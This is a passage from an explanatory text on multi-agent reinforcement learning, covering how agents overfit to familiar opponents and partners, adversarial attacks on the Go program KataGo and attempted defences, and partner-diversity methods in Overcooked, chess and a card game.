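Agents can also overfit to an opponent that is learning alongside them. Lanctot and colleagues measured this by training pairs of agents together in games, with each agent treating the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs.

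Their measure is called *joint-policy correlation*. The results form a square table, with a row for each run's first player and a column for each run's second player. Each cell gives the pair's average combined reward over 100 episodes. The cells on the diagonal show agents playing with the partner they trained with, and the other cells show agents playing with strangers. If D is the average on the diagonal and O is the average elsewhere, the proportion of reward lost is

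loss = (D − O) / D

The researchers tested this in three games on a grid. In laser tag, an agent earned a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In gathering, the agents collected apples. In pathfind, both earned a point when both reached their destinations. The agents could see only the part of the map around them.

| Game | Average with training partner | Average with a stranger | Loss |
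|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The averages for the middle map give a loss of 61%, slightly below the published figure.)

The strangers had trained under identical conditions, so they were presumably about as skilled as the original partners. The loss therefore comes mainly from unfamiliarity rather than a change in strength. It was larger on bigger maps, where agents could see a smaller share of what was happening, and almost disappeared in gathering and pathfind, where an agent could do well without responding closely to the other's behaviour.

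In laser tag, an agent lost no points when the other tagged it, so the combined reward measures how often the two agents tagged each other, not who would win. The total was probably lower between strangers because each agent had learned where its own partner usually went and aimed less well at one with other habits. In principle, strangers could instead have been better at avoiding the beam.

Lanctot and colleagues made agents much less dependent on familiar partners by training them in ten levels, with those at each level facing a mixture of policies from the levels below. The loss in reward from playing with unfamiliar partners fell to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest. Average rewards with familiar partners fell by only about 7% on these two maps.

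### Beating a superhuman program without playing well

Experiments on KataGo show that an agent can overfit to a very strong opponent. KataGo learned Go by self-play and is far stronger than the best human players when it searches ahead. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position, and it learned only from its own moves.

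The adversary started with a random network and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so its first opponent was an early KataGo checkpoint with no search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later checkpoint or to one that searched more. It could also learn from games it lost, because it was trained to predict details such as which player would control each point on the board. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

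In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

More search reduced the adversary's success but did not stop it:

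| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 steps, while at 10 million it would take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues note that this is surprising if cycles become less common as players get stronger, as the spinning-top picture suggests.

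The adversary therefore trained against increasingly strong opponents, up to a superhuman one, without becoming good at Go. Strong opponents do not force a learner to acquire general skill if exploiting a weakness they share is easier. Here the researchers wanted the adversary to overfit, because its purpose was to find such a weakness.

Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost any opponent.

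KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. Commentators had thought even one win would be a success for Shin. He won the deciding game by building territory and avoiding complicated fights. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours for the game.

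### Three attempts to repair the weakness

Some weaknesses are easy to remove. An earlier adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into ending the game too soon. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The ring strategy, which they found after this fix, has been much harder to stop.

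KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions containing rings, 0.08% in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against networks that used even a little search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network that used 4,096 search steps per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One ran for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved program. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer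 can compare distant points directly.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI. All five results involve versions of the ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues also found a different strategy, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An adversary using this strategy won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

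The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high levels of search.

The program's defence did not carry over well to new versions of the attack, in which the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences minor, but each new version could defeat a program that had learned to stop the last. Tseng and colleagues conclude that learning to defend against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all of them. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks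 took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

### Why self-play left the gap

KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and fail on large rings. The transformer result makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 search steps, without having trained against it.

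Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a copy of the learner shares its blind spots. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer similarly says that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn how to handle them, and that its knowledge of ordinary fights does not carry over well enough.

This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments do not prove it. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one network design as the cause, but they did not train a comparable Go program without self-play. Wang and colleagues also report that another team beat a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 search steps. This extends the finding to another program, but that program also learned by self-play.

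Researchers have since looked for weaknesses in other ways. Samvelyan describes MADRID, which searches for situations that make an existing policy fail, without training an adversary. *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a study of poker and other games, tested agents when an adversary took away some of their moves. In a family of small poker games, it reports that the adversary's advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 situations to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. An ordinary opponent cannot remove a player's legal moves, however, so this is a different kind of weakness from the one in Go.

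### Exploiting a weak player on purpose

Learning an opponent's weaknesses can be the right goal. For an air hockey team that knew it would face only the baseline, Orsula's first agent would be the better choice, because it won by a much larger margin. AlphaStar's exploiters were also meant to learn their opponents' weaknesses. Overfitting is a problem when the agent will meet opponents unlike those it trained against.

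In the rock-paper-scissors example, a learner can choose how much risk to take. It could play paper on half its turns and pick each of the three moves with equal probability on the rest.

| Learner's policy | Average against the player who chooses rock half the time | Average against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Half paper, half equal choice | +0.125 | −0.5 |
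| Equal choice | 0 | 0 |

For each extra 0.1 points per game the learner gains against the weak player, it risks losing 0.4 against another opponent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which opponents it will face. If some future opponents always play scissors and the rest resemble the weak player, always playing paper scores better on average than choosing each move with equal probability only when fewer than one in five opponents play scissors.

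Experiments in six-card Leduc poker show a similar trade-off. Lanctot and colleagues compared their mixture-trained agents with agents trained by *neural fictitious self-play*. The mixture-trained agents' exploitability fell faster at first, but the agents trained by neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. The mixture-trained agents won more against a set of fixed players, including one that moved at random. The researchers suggest that, by practising against varied policies, these agents had learned to recognise an opponent's flaws and adjust during a game.

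## Does practice with partners of mixed skill make an agent more robust?

Practice with less skilled partners helps in cooperative games, where an agent trained only with skilled partners can be nearly useless when paired with a beginner. There is less evidence for competitive games. In a card-game experiment from November 2026, agents that played more games against fixed opponents did better against outsiders but ranked lower among the trained agents. Many experiments add weaker players and unfamiliar styles of play at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps.

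### Why self-play fails in a shared kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why another player's mistakes do more damage in cooperation than in competition. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for the opponent's best reply, and any worse reply only helps it. In their competitive example, the agent expects three points and gets seven. In a *common-payoff game*, where both players receive the same reward, an agent that relies on a perfect partner suffers when the partner makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects eight points and gets one.

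For competitive games, this argument assumes that the agent plays well in any position that follows an opponent's mistake. Learned policies may not do so. After training with a perfect player, for example, Hoyle lost games to a random one.

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, then trained networks to imitate them. They used one imitator as a training partner and another, trained on separate recordings, as a test partner.

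Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test imitator. Agents that had practised with the first imitator did much better with the test imitator. The test imitator's limited skill explains only part of the self-play agents' drop, because an agent trained directly with it also scored much higher than they did.

The pattern was weaker with real people. Sixty participants each played with one type of agent. Agents trained with an imitator did better than self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the self-play agents in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitator could not do.

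Some of those habits had little to do with skill. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it while a person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone going round in a particular direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. Two copies of the same agent don't have these problems, because they share *conventions*, which are arbitrary choices that work as long as both players make them.

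The imitator also behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may have benefited from encountering more situations rather than from encountering human play. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Partners saved at three stages of skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents for the same kind of kitchen without any recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), first trains 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points, which can lead them to different conventions. The researchers keep three checkpoints of each agent, from before training, from when it earned half its final reward, and from the end of training. A new learner then trains with all 96 checkpoints, each equally likely to be its partner. The partners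 no longer learn, so the learner has to adapt to them.

To test whether the less skilled partners mattered, the researchers trained another version with only the 32 finished agents as partners. They also varied the partners' network designs. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game over five kitchens.

| Training partners | Tested with a human imitator | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
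|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages of skill (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three stages, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

When trained without the less skilled partners, the learner delivered fewer than half as many soups with the human imitator, and only about one per game with an untrained partner. An agent that has only trained with competent partners may never learn to do the whole job itself.

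FCP has an advantage in the last two columns because some of its training partners were untrained agents, as were all the test partners in one column and a third of those in the other. The human imitator is a fairer test because none of these learners had practised with one.

The smaller number of partners does not explain the drop. When Strouse and colleagues used four self-play agents, each at three stages of skill, for a total of 12 partners, the learner still delivered 8.4 soups with the imitator. Twelve partners of mixed skill were therefore much more useful than 32 experts.

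In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by several methods. Teams with an FCP agent delivered the most soups on average, significantly more than teams with the version trained only with finished agents. People also preferred FCP agents to all the others. The FCP agents used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

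FCP also beat agents that had trained with a human imitator, but this comparison is less decisive. The researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the imitator on half of that data, so a better imitator might have narrowed the gap.

### Skill, style and preferences

A half-trained checkpoint is less skilled than the finished agent, but it may also have different habits. Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so their ablation does not show which stage mattered or whether lower skill was the reason.

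Varying the partners' network designs raised deliveries with the imitator from 4.7 to 7.0 when all the partners were finished agents, but it did not help when the learner already had partners at three stages. This suggests that mixed skill was the more useful kind of variety here. But the designs included very small networks and networks without memory, which may also have played less well, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of style either.

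Training with partners of mixed skill does not prepare an agent for every partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that accepts onion or tomato soup and a person who wants to cook only with tomatoes. The FCP agent added onions anyway, which produced mixed soups worth nothing. FCP's training partners varied in skill, but they had all learned from the same reward, so none had a reason to avoid onions.

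Other researchers have tried to increase variety of style directly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to follow different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that knew only one would have been a poor partner for some of them.

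However, more variety is not always better. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul argue in *Diversity Is Not All You Need* that training partners should also be specialists, each with its own consistent way of playing. They found that one popular way of making partners differ produced varied specialists, but these partners were overfitted, which made them less useful for training.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

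Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it could not rely on habits that suit only one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Jha and colleagues supported this idea. The 2026 paper's own method, CECP, combines varied kitchens with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of training.

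In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved to new places. Self-play across many layouts solved that problem, but the agents still did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the partner and the layout were new, they scored about half as much as CECP agents.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also had 73 people play Overcooked with six types of agent in two kitchens. CECP agents scored highest, although they had never trained in either kitchen and four of the five other types, including FCP, had trained in both. Partner variety may not fully explain this result, because CECP agents also learned to predict what would happen next, and removing that part of their training clearly lowered their scores with unfamiliar agents.

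CECP's training partners were about as varied as FCP's and less varied than CoMeDi's. The researchers measured how differently the agents in each group would act in the same situations, on a scale where zero means identical behaviour. CECP's partners scored 0.30, FCP's 0.31 and CoMeDi's 0.43. The agent trained with the most varied group was therefore not the best partner for people, though differences in kitchens and training prevent a direct comparison.

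CECP agents seem to recognise how skilled a partner is. A simple classifier could predict from an agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its predictions became more accurate as the game went on. In one situation, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled. With a less skilled partner, it more often used the onion to complete another pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

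### The strongest engine is not the best teammate

Skill is easier to separate from style in chess. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong engines with Maia, a program that imitates human players at a chosen rating. The main version imitated players rated about 1100, who are better than only about 20% of players on the website Lichess. In their tag-team game, each side had a strong engine and a copy of Maia, and a coin toss before every move decided which of the two played it. Maia could therefore ruin a winning attack that the strong engine had set up.

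The researchers tried to outdo Leela, a superhuman engine that learned ordinary chess by self-play, with three other agents. The first looked two moves ahead and considered that either a strong or a weak player might make each move. The second added tree search to Maia. The third was a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 tag-team games.

| Strong partner | Score against Leela in ordinary chess | Score with Maia against Leela and Maia |
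|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead engine | 14.0% | 66.5% |
| Maia with tree search | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Leela trained on team games | 12.5% | 55.0% |
| Maia alone | 0.0% | 7.5% |

All three alternatives were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess but better in a team with Maia. The last row shows that being weaker was not enough to make an engine a better teammate. Only the retrained Leela learned from games with a weaker partner. Its advantage was modest but repeatable, as eight separate training runs scored between 53.5% and 56.0%.

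Some of the advantage came from exploiting the weak opponent. A version of the look-ahead engine that only set traps for the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own Maia scored 57.0%. The experiment therefore measures how well an engine copes with weak players, both as partners and as opponents.

Hamade and colleagues then replaced the weaker player with a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900, and separately with Stockfish, a different engine that they weakened to the level of the 1100 Maia. The first replacement changes mainly skill, and the second changes style while keeping skill about the same.

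| Engine prepared for | Weaker player in the test | Look-ahead engine | Retrained Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 55.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| Maia 1100 | Weakened Stockfish | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Weakened Stockfish | Maia 1100 | 43.5% | 48.5% |

Both engines still beat Leela's team after a change of skill, but lost after a change of style. Learning to work with one weak player therefore did not teach them to work with weak players in general. The experiment shows that an unfamiliar partner can make an engine perform worse, but it did not test whether practice with several partners would reduce this effect.

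Engines prepared for a stronger partner also adapted better to a weaker one than the reverse. In the tag-team game and a second team game, all the engines prepared for the 1900 Maia beat Leela's team when partnered with the 1100 Maia, but some engines prepared for the 1100 Maia lost when partnered with the 1900 Maia. Hamade and colleagues suggest that engines prepared for the weaker Maia took risks to set traps, which backfired when the stronger Maia avoided them.

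### More fixed opponents in a card game

The same question arises in competitive games when an agent will face opponents unlike itself. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. A player who draws the Exploding Kitten card loses unless they hold a card that defuses it.

Two of the five training recipes, A and A-plus, differed in a single setting. Agents in both first learned to imitate a hand-written bot and five programs that had trained with different algorithms. They then played 1.25 million games against a pool that began with 30 fixed opponents and gained a checkpoint of the learner every 10,000 games. Both recipes used a form of PFSP that favours even games, but 40% of the time A-plus chose only among the fixed opponents.

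Ananda Kumar took the 20 highest-rated agents from all the recipes and had each pair play 2,000 games. Each agent also played a random player, the hand-written bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. In the table, a playoff rank of 1 is best.

| Recipe | Agents in playoff | Language models' average score against them | Win rate against random player | Win rate against hand-written bot | Average playoff rank |
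|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 5 | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| B-ppo | 1 | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| D | 2 | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

(Agents in each B recipe imitated six checkpoints of one program. D's agents started from scratch, with the random player as their only fixed opponent.)

A-plus did best against all four outside opponents, and the language models won half as often against it as against A. But the three A-plus agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents that mostly play their own checkpoints learn to beat strong players that resemble them, while agents that keep playing fixed opponents learn to handle unfamiliar play.

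The training records partly support this explanation. A-plus played 94% of its games against fixed opponents in the first tenth of training and 58% in the last tenth. B-grpo's share fell from 91% to 31%, and D's from 45% to 3%. A has no record because it trained before the researcher began logging this figure. By the end of A-plus's training, about 29% of the choices outside the 40% guaranteed to fixed opponents must also have gone to them. If the same rule behaved similarly in A, the guarantee roughly doubled the fixed opponents' share.

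### How much the card game can show

Two of the four outside opponents, the random player and the hand-written bot, belonged to the pool of fixed opponents, so A-plus had probably practised against them more often than A had. The other two, both language models, were held out of training, which makes them the better test of robustness. Each agent played 200 games against each model. A-plus's agents won 92.5 to 92.8% of these games, and A's agents won 82.5 to 87.2%.

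That gap is too large to be luck in the test games, but it could still come from luck in training, because Ananda Kumar used one random seed for every recipe. The three A-plus agents are checkpoints from a single training run, and so are the five A agents. The experiment also tried only two values of the guarantee, zero and 40%, so it can't show how the effect grows with the share of fixed opponents.

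The guarantee may lower playoff rank less than it first appears to. A-plus ranked only 3.7 places below A on average, and A ranked well below B-grpo, which differed from both in its teachers and fixed opponents. Most of the gap between A-plus and the top of the playoff therefore cannot come from the guarantee.

An agent can also do well in both kinds of test. The playoff winner, from B-grpo, beat all 19 other agents and won 92.2% of its games against the language models, about the same as A-plus's agents. Across the 20 agents, rank in the playoff was almost unrelated to rank against the language models (correlation −0.12).

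The comparison also doesn't separate skill from style. The fixed opponents were mostly weaker than the trained learner, but they also came from several algorithms and a set of hand-written rules, while the learner's checkpoints shared its training history. A-plus therefore played against more weak opponents and more unfamiliar ones. An experiment could separate these effects by guaranteeing games against the learner's own old checkpoints in one condition and against equally weak opponents from other algorithms in another.

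A cooperative version would vary skill and style separately among the training partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes a suitable starting point. Its 16 training partners vary in style because their training objective rewards different behaviour, and in skill because they include early checkpoints. Removing each source of variety in turn, while keeping the number of partners the same, would show how much each contributes.

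### What variety costs

Most of the computation in Fictitious Co-Play goes into training the partners. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, so 32 partners and one learner required 33 billion, compared with one billion for a single self-play agent. Saving early checkpoints adds partners of lower skill with almost no extra computation, because each partner passes through those stages anyway. Varying skill this way therefore takes much less computation than adding variety that requires another training run.

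A smaller group of partners can provide much of the benefit. A learner trained with four self-play agents instead of 32 delivered about 80% as many soups with the human imitator, and its training took five billion steps in total. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8.

*PopGen* (2026) varied the number of distinct partners while keeping the learner's training budget fixed. Every group had eight partners, but some were copies. Going from three distinct partners to four improved the learner's performance by 34%, so more varied practice can help even without more training. The fixed budget does not include creating the partners.

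It may be possible to produce partners with fewer resources. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model that generates new partners by blending the styles of existing ones, and reports better results with real people than earlier methods achieved. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) notes that methods for increasing partner variety often require a lot of resources and still produce partners unlike real people.

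These experiments measure how well the finished agents play, not how quickly they improved. Strouse and colleagues warn against comparing their training curves, because an FCP learner that spends a third of its games with untrained partners will score lower in training even if it plays better. It is therefore unclear how much practising with mixed partners slows learning, though in the matchbox experiments a partly random opponent slowed learning and still produced the better player.
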